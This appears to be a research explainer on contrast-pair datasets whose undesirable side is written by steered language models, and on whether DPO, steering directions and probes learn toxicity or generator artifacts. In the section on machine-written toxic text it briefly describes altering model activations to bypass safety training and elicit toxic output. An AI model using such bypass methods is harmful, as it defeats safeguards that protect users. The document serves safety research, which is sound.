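# Contrast pairs with machine-steered negative examples: do models learn the concept or the generator's artifacts?

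## Background: what a contrast pair is and how models learn from it

A contrast pair is two texts, usually for the same prompt, only one of which shows an unwanted trait. Researchers use these pairs to train language models to avoid toxicity, flattery or invented facts, and to build detectors for the same faults. Real examples of a fault can be scarce, so some researchers generate them by steering a language model toward the trait as it writes.

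One manufactured pair starts from the words "NY 92 begins as", which look like the opening of a Wikipedia sentence about a state road in New York. An ordinary language model continued with "a short film, then it becomes a series of interviews", while the same model, pushed toward toxicity, continued with "a dumpster fire in a garbage dump" and went on to an obscenity. The first continuation is harmless but, like the second, has nothing to do with a road. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made some 24,000 pairs of this kind in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, and Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) reprint this one in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*.

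The undesirable side of a pair is the text that shows the unwanted trait. A name is less ambiguous than a plus or minus sign because papers use the signs differently. Lee and colleagues mark the nontoxic text with a plus, while Uppaal and colleagues mark the toxic text with one. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), a plus means only that some property is present, desirable or not.

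### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The text it writes after the prompt is called the continuation. GPT-2, the small, older model behind the NY 92 pair, produced the harmless side by picking the most probable token at every step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a continuation gives the probability of the whole continuation, which preference training adjusts.

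To make a prediction, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers at any point inside the model are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. After any given layer, the list therefore equals the token's original numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate.

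GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 numbers per token. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in 1,024-dimensional space. A researcher can also represent a whole text as one point, using either the activation at its last token or the average over all its tokens. Two groups of texts then form two clouds of points, and we can ask which direction leads from one cloud to the other.

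### Learning a preference

The first thing a model can learn from contrast pairs is to write more like one side and less like the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method that matters most here, usually shortened to DPO. It adjusts the model to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

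Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred text and $y_l$ the undesirable one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The gain $g$ of a text measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the text has become since training began, and is negative if the text has become less probable. The constant $\beta$ scales the preferred text's lead, $g_w - g_l$, the logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm turns a small number into a large penalty. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

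At the first step the two models are identical, so the lead is zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred text $y_w$ and halves that of the undesirable text $y_l$, the scaled lead becomes about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

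The form of the loss rests on an assumption about people. DPO supposes that every text has a hidden reward $r$, and that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, a rule that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It then asks which model would earn the most reward while paying a price, set by $\beta$, for drifting away from the reference. That model has a known form:

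$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both texts share the prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which leaves the loss above. No separate reward model is necessary. The reference model still limits drift implicitly, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). With a large $\beta$, a small shift in probabilities is enough to make the loss small, so the model stays close to where it started.

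The loss contains four probabilities but no information about why $y_l$ is undesirable, such as its toxicity. If the undesirable texts are also longer or clumsier than the others, then making long or clumsy text less probable also lowers the loss.

### Learning a direction

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. The practice leans on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts such as honesty or toxicity correspond roughly to straight lines in that space. The usual recipe is to subtract one average from another:

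$$d_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell(A) - \bar{h}_\ell(B), \qquad \bar{h}_\ell(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h_\ell(t)$$

$A$ is the set of texts with the property, $B$ is the set without it, and $h_\ell(t)$ is the activation that text $t$ produces at layer $\ell$. The bar marks the average over a set $S$, here $A$ or $B$. The resulting vector points from one set's average to the other's, and its length measures how far apart the two averages are, according to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

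Researchers then use the vector in one of two ways. In activation steering, they add a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model writes, which pushes the output toward the concept, or away from it if the multiple is negative. They can also leave the model unchanged and measure how far a new text's activation lies along the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn against reading too much into successful steering. A direction that steers refusal, for example, may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

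With paired texts, the formula becomes the average of the differences within each pair, which gives the same result. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use pairs because holding the prompt constant isolates the behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables". Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, so the two texts are nearly identical and the subtraction removes what they share.

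The subtraction does not remove anything that occurs in only one text of the pair. After "NY 92 begins as", the two continuations share almost no phrases, and the subtraction keeps every consistent difference between such texts, including unwanted ones.

### Learning a detector

A detector gives each text a score for how likely it is to show the trait. Some detectors are text classifiers, often language models with extra training. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, for example, put a yes-or-no question about the text to a trained model and use the probability of the token "yes" as the score. Others are probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A linear probe computes

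$$p(\text{trait} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the scores match the labels. The weights form a vector in activation space, so a trained probe also supplies a direction, and a direction can serve as a rough probe.

A successful probe shows that its input carries information that tracks the labels, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to find hypotheses and other methods to test them. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out a second limit, which matters more here: the experimenter has to decide in advance which property to probe for. The experimenter may call that property toxicity, but the labels are the only information about it that the probe receives in training.

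The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad example above a random good one. If three toxic texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the toxic text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient for research because it needs no cut-off between "toxic" and "harmless". A working filter does need one, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) acknowledges that real lie detectors must also keep false alarms under a strict limit, which AUROC does not guarantee.

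### Where the undesirable side comes from

People are the oldest source of contrasting examples. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on more than half a million online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and Panickssery and colleagues took most of their multiple-choice questions from a human-written collection.

Researchers can also let a model write normally and sort the results afterwards. In the standard DPO recipe, the reference model produces two continuations for a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Other projects have annotators mark unsupported claims in model answers, or use an automatic score to sort the outputs. For toxicity, researchers can label texts above one score as undesirable and texts below a lower score as acceptable.

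They can also tell a model to misbehave. This sometimes takes an adversarial prompt written to get around the model's safety training, but a plain-language description of a trait can be enough. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure that needs only such a description to extract a persona vector, which is a direction for a character trait.

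The remaining source is a steered generator, a language model that researchers push toward a trait as it generates text. They do this either by activation steering or by guided decoding, which uses a classifier or a second model to change the generator's next-word choices.

Steering appeals to researchers mainly because well-trained models rarely misbehave. Deshpande and colleagues call this a paradox of safety training, because the better the training works, the fewer natural examples of misbehavior remain for training the next detector. This shortage makes some analyses impossible. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), six of eight models refused almost every harmful request, so for most of them the researchers had too few cases of compliance to compute the refusal direction.

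Steering is also a convenient way to produce negative examples. A steered generator accepts any prompt, so every harmless continuation can be paired with an undesirable one that has the same opening words, and a project can generate as many pairs as it needs. Deshpande and colleagues estimate each steering vector from only 128 contrast pairs and then generate a reply to every prompt in the training set. Nobody has to read the output to label it, since the label is determined by whether the steering was on.

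### The confound

That last convenience creates a problem, because if every undesirable text comes from a steered generator and no good text does, the labels "toxic" and "written under steering" apply to exactly the same texts.

Two factors are confounded when they always change together, so more of the same data cannot show which one is responsible for a result. Suppose someone practises telling strong coffee from weak on a tray where all the strong coffee is in blue cups and all the weak coffee is in white ones. The learner soon gets every cup right, but may be tasting the strength or just looking at the colour of the cup. More coffees from the same tray would not show which, but a few strong ones in white cups would.

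The texts in a contrast pair are meant to differ in toxicity, but they can also differ in generator artifacts, which are regular features of a text that come from how it was produced and not from the target concept. Length is an obvious candidate, and Deshpande and colleagues track it because detectors could "spuriously latch onto" such surface shifts. Repetition and strained phrasing are other candidates. The harmless texts can have artifacts too, because always choosing the most probable token also produces unusual writing.

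In the toxicity pairs, the steered generator's artifacts may be a better clue to the label than toxicity is. For the prompt "National netball associations have", the steered continuation says that they have pulled the plug on a tournament. This is not toxic, yet the dataset labels it undesirable, and Uppaal and colleagues note that there are other such cases. A learner could get this pair right by recognising the steered generator's output, but would have no grounds for doing so if it judged toxicity alone.

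None of this proves that models learn the artifact. Obscenities are easy to learn, quite possibly easier than a faint statistical trace of steering, and a model may well learn some of both. The usual test on held-out pairs cannot distinguish a detector of toxicity from a detector of steering. The undesirable texts in the test come from the same steered generator as those in training, so both detectors would get an equally high AUROC. Telling them apart requires either toxic text produced without steering or harmless text from a steered generator.

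## How a steered generator writes the undesirable text

Steering changes the probabilities from which a language model samples each token. The change is similar at every step, so it leaves regular traces in the text, and we can predict many of them from the steering method alone.

### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced the method behind the NY 92 pair, usually called PPLM. It joins an ordinary language model to a small classifier for the trait. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text $x$ given a trait $a$ is

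$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

The language model gives $p(x)$, the plausibility of the text, and the classifier gives $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text shows the trait. Nobody can compute the product of the two for every possible text, so PPLM approximates it by nudging the model as it writes.

For every token it has read, a transformer stores numbers called keys and values, which it uses to predict later tokens. PPLM leaves the model's weights alone and edits this store, $H_t$. At each step the model makes a provisional prediction, and the classifier scores it for the trait. PPLM then computes the gradient of that score, which is the direction in which small changes to the stored numbers raise it fastest, and moves a little way along it:

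$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H_t + \Delta H_t)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The edit $\Delta H_t$ starts at zero, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the denominator limits the effect of large gradients. After three to ten updates, the model predicts again from the edited store and samples a token. The procedure then repeats for the next token.

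Without constraints, this steering soon produces nonsense that the classifier scores highly. PPLM therefore adds a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the edited next-token probabilities are from the original ones. It also samples each token from a weighted geometric mean of the edited and original probabilities, and Dathathri and colleagues limited the choice to the ten most probable tokens. An optional last step generates several texts, discards the repetitive ones and keeps the one with the highest classifier score.

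Gradient steering pushes the model toward whatever raises the score most easily. In the simplest version of PPLM, the "classifier" is only a list of topic words, and the score is the logarithm of their total probability. When steered toward the topic of space, the model continued "The pizza" with a description of a restaurant with "space for an outdoor space space". Dathathri and colleagues found that large steps make the model repeat the listed words, and that stopping the edits after 20 tokens helps. Related words that aren't on the list also become more probable.

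A trained classifier has no explicit word list, but it still weights some words far more than others. Lee and colleagues used a toxicity probe to guide their generator. Of the six tokens that align best with that probe, five are obscenities and the sixth is "holes", presumably a fragment of one of the others. Text generated this way should contain too many obscenities, and perhaps the token "holes" too often.

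The 2019 experiments also measured how much steering reduced fluency. Nine professional annotators rated the fluency of texts from 1 to 5, with three ratings per text. When the target was positive or negative sentiment, unsteered GPT-2 averaged 3.54 and a single steered draw averaged 2.79. Picking the best of several steered draws raised the average to 3.29, and the share of texts with the target sentiment rose from 19.3% without steering to 73.7%. Steering toward a topic with a word list reduced fluency less, from 3.60 to 3.39 for single draws.

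Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, did not reflect the loss of fluency. It is low when a separate language model assigns high probability to the text's tokens. For sentiment, it was 42.1 without steering and 41.8 with it.

### DExperts: adding and subtracting word scores

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steer with two extra language models instead of a classifier. The expert has had additional training on text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert on text with the unwanted one. A language model first gives every token a score and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get probabilities. DExperts changes the scores before that last step:

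$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z$ holds the base model's scores, $z^{+}$ the expert's and $z^{-}$ the anti-expert's. Liu and colleagues wanted less toxicity, so they used their toxic model as the anti-expert. Swapping the expert and anti-expert makes the same formula produce toxic text.

Suppose that only three words can follow "The meeting was a", that the toxic model is now the expert, and that $\alpha$ is 2:

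| Next word | Base score | Toxic expert | Non-toxic anti-expert | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 70.5% | 15.5% |
| mess | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 26.0% | 42.2% |
| circus | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The expert and the anti-expert differ by only one point on "circus", yet its probability grows twelvefold. At a strength of 3.2, which Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, "circus" would have a 75% probability and the other two words would share the rest. Steering therefore turns small but consistent differences between the two models into heavy overuse of some words, and the text becomes less varied as the strength rises.

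Liu and colleagues limit the damage by first discarding unlikely words. They keep the smallest set of words that covers 90% of the base model's probability, and steering can only reorder the words in that set. In the example, "success" and "mess" already cover 96.5%, so the generator could never write "circus". This keeps the text fluent but excludes the surprising words that human abuse often contains.

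The extra models also bring in the style of their training text. Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment experts on movie reviews, and an expert writing alone tended to turn every continuation toward movies. Subtracting an anti-expert trained on the same domain should cancel much of this. For toxicity, the toxic and non-toxic models were both trained on online comments. When Liu and colleagues replaced the non-toxic model with the base model, perplexity rose from 32.4 to 52.0 and the measure of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.84 to 0.73. They attribute this to a less effective contrast, but comment style that no longer cancels may be part of the reason.

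In the human evaluation of steering away from toxicity, three crowdworkers judged each of 960 pairs of continuations, which compared DExperts with four other systems. They rated DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2 and chose its continuation as the less toxic one ten percentage points more often than GPT-2's. The closest case to writing the undesirable side is steering toward negative sentiment, where perplexity rose from 29.3 to 45.9 while the variety of phrases hardly changed. Liu and colleagues suspected that a sudden negative turn after a positive prompt might surprise readers.

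### ToxiGen: a classifier inside the search

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. GPT-3 generated most of them by ordinary sampling from a prompt of example sentences. For 14,174 of them (about 5%), a classifier helped guide the search for the next words. The search kept several partial sentences, extended each one, and ranked the results by a weighted sum of the log-probabilities from the language model and the classifier.

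Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted cases that existing detectors get wrong, so after toxic examples the search favoured sentences that the classifier rated benign, and after benign examples it favoured sentences that the classifier rated toxic. We would therefore expect the reverse of PPLM's artifact, with words that the classifier overweights being rare in the toxic sentences and common in the harmless ones. GPT-3 wrote both halves of the dataset, so knowing that a machine wrote a sentence does not reveal its label.

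Classifier guidance also made the labels less reliable. For each of 125 prompts, Hartvigsen and colleagues generated one sentence with the classifier and one without, and asked annotators to rate both. When the prompts were toxic, annotators rated 67.7% of the sentences generated without the classifier as toxic, but only 40.3% of those generated with it.

Annotators also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each of 792 statements from the dataset, and the majority said a person for 90.5% of them. This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because all 792 were machine-written and annotators who always answered "human" would have produced a figure of 100%. A trained model might also pick up patterns that readers don't notice.

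Training HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, on ToxiGen raised its AUROC from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's human-checked test set. On three sets of human-written text, its AUROC rose only from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71. Generator artifacts could explain part of that gap, but so could differences in the kind of hate each set contains.

### Activation steering: adding a vector

Activation steering needs no classifier while the model writes, only a direction $v$ to add to the activations $h$:

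$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the addition. Deshpande and colleagues apply the addition at the most recent token and repeat it for every new token until the text ends. Its size does not depend on what the model has already written, so an insult in the first sentence does not weaken the push toward another in the second.

The effect on words is easiest to see if the addition happens just before the model computes its scores. The score of word $k$ is then $w_k \cdot h$, where $w_k$ is that word's own vector, and steering changes it to

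$$w_k \cdot (h + \lambda v) = w_k \cdot h + \lambda\,(w_k \cdot v)$$

The last term is a fixed bonus for each word. If $w_k \cdot v$ is 1 higher for one word than for another, steering multiplies the first word's odds against the second by 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$, by 20 at $\lambda = 3$ and by 148 at $\lambda = 5$. The bonus is the same whether or not the word has just appeared, which can lead to repetition. In DExperts, both extra models take the text so far as input, so the change in scores can depend on it. When the steering vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers transform it, so the bonus is no longer exactly constant.

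In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that in a simplified model, the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls as steering strength grows. But the words with the greatest log-odds, meaning those whose average log-probability after examples with the concept most exceeds their average after examples without it, keep gaining probability until they have almost all of it. Words unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths, which leaves a middle range where the trait is strong and the text still has some variety. The proof assumes that each concept has its own separate vocabulary and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Neither assumption is realistic, but experiments on eleven language models supported the predictions.

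The favoured words are therefore those that best separate the example texts used to build the vector, whether or not they relate to the trait. If the undesirable examples happen to share a quirk, as they easily can in a set of only 128 pairs, the generator can copy it into thousands of new texts.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting, with relevance scores of 44.0 and roughly 80. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), coherence collapsed sooner when researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B toward extreme personas than toward neutral ones. This is a problem for generating undesirable examples, which usually requires steering toward an extreme.

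Too much steering can also make text either repetitive or incoherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one model that wrote strings such as "contentment contentment", which have low perplexity because they are so predictable, and another that slipped into Chinese, with perplexity above 2,400. To catch both problems, *CircuitSteer* (2026) rejects settings where perplexity is far below or far above normal. This check can still miss a batch that mixes repetitive and incoherent texts, because their average perplexity could be normal. Moderate steering can leave text intact, however, and one small model in the emotion study became slightly more predictable without losing coherence.

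### The artifacts to expect

| Artifact | How steering produces it | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Overused words | The classifier, the extra models or the vector give some words the largest boost | Compare word frequencies with human text that shows the trait |
| Repetition | The push continues after the word has appeared | Count repeated phrases within each text |
| Loss of coherence | The push competes with the model's own prediction | Ask human readers, and do not rely on perplexity |
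| Narrow variety | Probability piles up on a few words | Count distinct words and phrases across the whole set |
| Changed length | Steering also alters the probability of stopping | Compare token counts on the two sides |
| Different sampling rule | Researchers draw tokens differently for the two sides | Count how often each text uses the model's most probable token |

We can't predict from theory whether steering will make text longer or shorter, because a model stops when it draws a special end marker, and steering can make that marker more or less probable, like any other token. In ToxiGen, the classifier-guided sentences averaged 102 characters and the others 88. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B wrote several hundred tokens per answer in its normal, compassionate state and far fewer under steering. But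 its malicious answers were also far shorter, so some of a length difference can come from the trait itself. Variety is more predictable. Deshpande and colleagues found that it consistently fell as they raised the steering strength.

Researchers can easily hold the sampling rule constant, since it has nothing to do with the trait, but they do not always do so. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, for example, every token of a harmless text is GPT-2's most probable next token, which is unlikely to be true of the toxic text. A learner that starts as a copy of GPT-2 already computes these probabilities, so it could tell the harmless texts from the toxic ones without any concept of toxicity.

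### How machine-written toxic text differs from human toxic text

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) make the closest recent comparison in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. They altered the activations of several models to bypass their safety training, asked them to rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones, and compared the results with toxic sentences written by humans. The human set contained 390 different insults, while the sets from five generators each contained between 293 and 367. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 used a single obscene intensifier 15,413 times, compared with 2,678 times in the human set.

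That word made up 56% of the uses of Qwen3's five most common toxic terms, compared with 42% for the top term in the human text. The smaller Llama 3 model's figure was 41%, so by this measure a generator does not always favor one word more than people do, though this model used fewer different insults. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the weaker results of models trained on the synthetic text to its narrow vocabulary, but among these five sets the best result came from a generator with only 310 different insults. These results are only indirect evidence about steering, because the altered activations removed refusals and an ordinary prompt elicited the toxicity.

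Even without steering, prompted text varies greatly with the model that generates it. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compared ten chats in which teenagers role-played cyberbullying with 120 chats from three language models. The teenagers who played bullies used 8.7 profanities per 100 tokens. Grok-2 used 37.6 in that role, Llama 3.3 used 8.9, and GPT-4o used far fewer than the teenagers.

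Llama 3.3 came closest to the teenagers' chats on profanity but had the least realistic mix of insults, with too many sexist remarks and attacks on relatives. Three expert raters nevertheless gave its chats 4.36 out of 5 for realism, almost the same as the teenagers' 4.38. People judging one excerpt at a time can easily miss a skew that appears only across many chats, but a classifier trained on the whole set can learn it. The comparison is small, and the "authentic" chats were staged.

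Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, describe a similar contrast in an older set of machine-written hate speech. GPT-4's text was coherent but formulaic, while text from OPT, an older open model, included forum-style fragments and leftovers from the prompt. They warn that detectors may learn such generator-specific features instead of hate speech. Machine-written text in general has regularities too, and *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that machine-written Reddit comments are longer and more repetitive than human ones. But if Grok-2 swears four times as much as teenagers and GPT-4o hardly at all, there is little reason to expect a detector that has learned one generator's level of profanity to work on the other's output.

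### When the guide is also the judge

Every classifier makes mistakes, and using one to steer a generator will produce text that triggers them. PPLM raises the classifier's score whether the increase comes from real toxicity or from an error. If the classifier treats the word "holes" as more toxic than it is, steering toward toxicity could produce a harmless sentence about holes in a road, which the same classifier would then label toxic.

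Suppose a model writes toxic text 1% of the time, and a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts but also 5% of harmless ones. In 10,000 texts, it flags 90 toxic ones and 495 harmless ones. If we keep only the flagged texts, about 15% of them are toxic. Unlike filtering, steering can make the model write toxic text more often, but it also favors harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags.

A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Dathathri and colleagues checked their sentiment results with human annotators and with a classifier trained on a different set of movie reviews from the guide's. The automatic sentiment judge in DExperts was less independent because it was trained on the same collection of reviews as the experts, so the crowdworkers' judgments carry more weight. Liu and colleagues point out that toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that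 mentions minority groups. If both the guide and the judge have this fault, steered text can score higher merely because it mentions such a group, and the judge will not detect the error.

When the label records only whether the steering was on, PPLM's guiding classifier both shapes the text and, in effect, labels it. That is how the netball sentence could end up on the undesirable side. Human labels remove this circularity, as they did for part of ToxiGen.

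## Theory: what the difference between the two sides contains

Steering leaves regular traces in the undesirable text, so it matters whether subtracting one side of a pair from the other removes them. Uppaal and colleagues, who edit models with the same PPLM pairs, describe explicitly what this difference contains. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), finds the directions that separate toxic from non-toxic text and deletes them from the model's weights without training.

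### Four parts of an embedding

ProFS represents each text by one embedding, which is the activation at the text's last token, as Uppaal and colleagues explain on the project's web page. For pair $i$, they assume that the toxic and non-toxic embeddings are sums of a few simple parts:

$$x_i^{\text{tox}} = a_i\,\mu + B f_i + C s_i + u_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{non}} = a_i'\,\mu + C s_i + u_i'$$

The vector $\mu$ is the corpus mean, the part that nearly all text shares, and $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the amounts of it in the two texts. The columns of $B$ are the toxic directions, and $f_i$ lists how strongly the toxic text expresses each one. The term $C s_i$ is the context, such as the subject matter, and $u_i$ and $u_i'$ are noise. Statisticians call this a factor model because a few hidden factors generate data with many coordinates.

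Using the same term $C s_i$ on both sides assumes that the two texts share exactly the same context. The NY 92 pair fits this assumption badly because its texts differ in subject, and the model can only represent that difference as noise.

### From subtraction to a toxic subspace

Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels the context:

$$x_i^{\text{tox}} - x_i^{\text{non}} = (a_i - a_i')\,\mu + B f_i + (u_i - u_i')$$

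The next step, centering, removes the $\mu$ term. ProFS estimates $\mu$ by averaging the non-toxic embeddings and removes the component along $\mu$ from every difference. The tokens closest to $\mu$ include the comma, "and", "the" and "in". A model needs these in any sentence, so an edit that deleted this direction from the model would damage its grammar.

Only the toxic part and the noise remain. If there were a single toxic direction and no noise, every difference would now be a multiple of the same vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) recovers such a vector from many noisy examples. It finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length across all the differences, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. With no noise, the first $k$ directions span exactly the toxic subspace, minus any component that lay along $\mu$.

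For GPT-2 Medium, Uppaal and colleagues keep two directions. They then change the weights so that the upper layers' feed-forward blocks can no longer add anything to the residual stream along those directions.

They also bound the error that noise causes. With one toxic direction and purely random noise, the bound is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{D}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ the number of coordinates. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 coordinates, so the sum is about 0.17 with 50 pairs and 0.08 with 500, before multiplying by an unknown constant. A few hundred pairs can therefore be enough, provided everything apart from toxicity varies randomly from pair to pair.

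### The first DPO step

DPO never subtracts embeddings explicitly, but Uppaal and colleagues show that its first update does something similar. They study a simplified model with one adjustable weight matrix $W$, in which the score of token $y$ after a text with embedding $x$ is $w_y^\top W x$. Up to a constant factor, the first DPO step changes the weights by

$$\Delta W \propto \sum_{i} \left( w_{y_i^{\text{non}}} (x_i^{\text{non}})^\top - w_{y_i^{\text{tox}}} (x_i^{\text{tox}})^\top \right)$$

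The update from a single DPO step is again a non-toxic term minus a toxic one, except that the vector of the next token multiplies each embedding. The two sides usually continue with different tokens, so the context no longer cancels, and DPO needs many pairs to average out both the context and the noise. Uppaal and colleagues therefore describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step.

The formula is exact only where both sides have the same preceding words. This is the case at the first token of the continuation, where the two sides differ only in their next tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes this case as steering along one direction, the difference between the output vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. After the two texts diverge, each side also contributes a term for the model's average prediction, and these terms do not cancel. If a steered generator overuses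 a word, that word's vector will recur in the sum whether or not the word is toxic.

Uppaal and colleagues also measured how much of the real first-step DPO gradient lies within the ProFS subspace, using 8, 32 and 128 pairs. The share rose with the number of pairs and was well above that of a random matrix, for which two directions out of 1,024 should capture about 4%. This supports the link between the two methods. But both methods start from differences between the same two kinds of text, so an artifact could produce this overlap as easily as toxicity could.

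### Adding the artifact

None of these equations has a term for the steered generator, so the extension below adds one. This extension is our own reasoning, not a result from Uppaal and colleagues.

Suppose that steering adds the same vector $q$ to the embedding of every undesirable text. For simplicity, let there be one toxic direction $b$, which text $i$ expresses with strength $f_i$. The difference after centering is then

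$$d_i = f_i\,b + q + \text{noise}$$

where $b$ and $q$ have already lost any component along $\mu$.

Subtraction does not remove $q$, because $q$ occurs on only one side. If the noise in one pair has a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate, averaging reduces the error per coordinate to about 0.09 with 500 pairs and about 0.01 with 24,000. But the average of $q$ over any number of pairs is still $q$, so a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

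Centering removes only the part of $q$ that lies along the corpus mean $\mu$. An artifact at 60 degrees to $\mu$ keeps 87% of its length, and one at right angles keeps all of it. If steering mostly changed the number of commas and articles, the resulting artifact might lie close to the direction of $\mu$, but there is no reason to expect this of repetition or overused insults.

The choice of $\mu$ matters here, and Uppaal and colleagues describe it inconsistently. Their algorithm uses the average of the non-toxic embeddings, but the web page defines $\mu$ as the mean of the differences, and an appendix to the paper describes discarding the first singular vector of the raw differences. Either alternative could delete much of a constant artifact, but would also delete much of the toxicity, because the artifact and the toxicity both contribute to the average difference.

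A small example in two dimensions shows the size of the problem. Let the concept be $(1, 0)$ and the artifact $(0, 0.8)$. The average difference is $(1, 0.8)$, and its cosine with the concept, which would be 1 for a perfect match, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2}} \approx 0.78$$

Cutting the artifact to 0.16 raises the cosine to 0.99. Suppose we delete the estimated direction from a toxic text written by a person, which has the concept but no artifact. With the larger artifact, 39% of the toxicity remains, compared with about 2.5% with the smaller one.

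Used as a detector, the direction with the larger artifact scores toxic text from the steered generator at 1.28, human-written toxic text at 0.78, harmless steered text at 0.50 and ordinary harmless text at 0. A cut-off of 0.64, halfway between the scores of the two kinds of training text, classifies all four correctly. If the artifact were 1.2 instead of 0.8, a halfway cut-off would still separate the training pairs perfectly, but it would miss the human-written toxic text and flag the harmless steered text. A moderate artifact can therefore leave the detector's classifications correct but still cause harm when the direction is used for another purpose.

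A trained probe may recover the concept less well than the average difference does, because training gives more weight to features that vary little within each side. Suppose toxicity has a standard deviation of 1 within each side and the artifact has a standard deviation of 0.4. The best linear classifier divides each feature's gap between the sides, 1 for toxicity and 0.8 for the artifact, by its variance, which gives weights of $1/1 = 1$ and $0.8/0.16 = 5$. The resulting direction has a cosine of about 0.20 with the concept, even though toxicity has the larger gap. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict a concept without being necessary to it.

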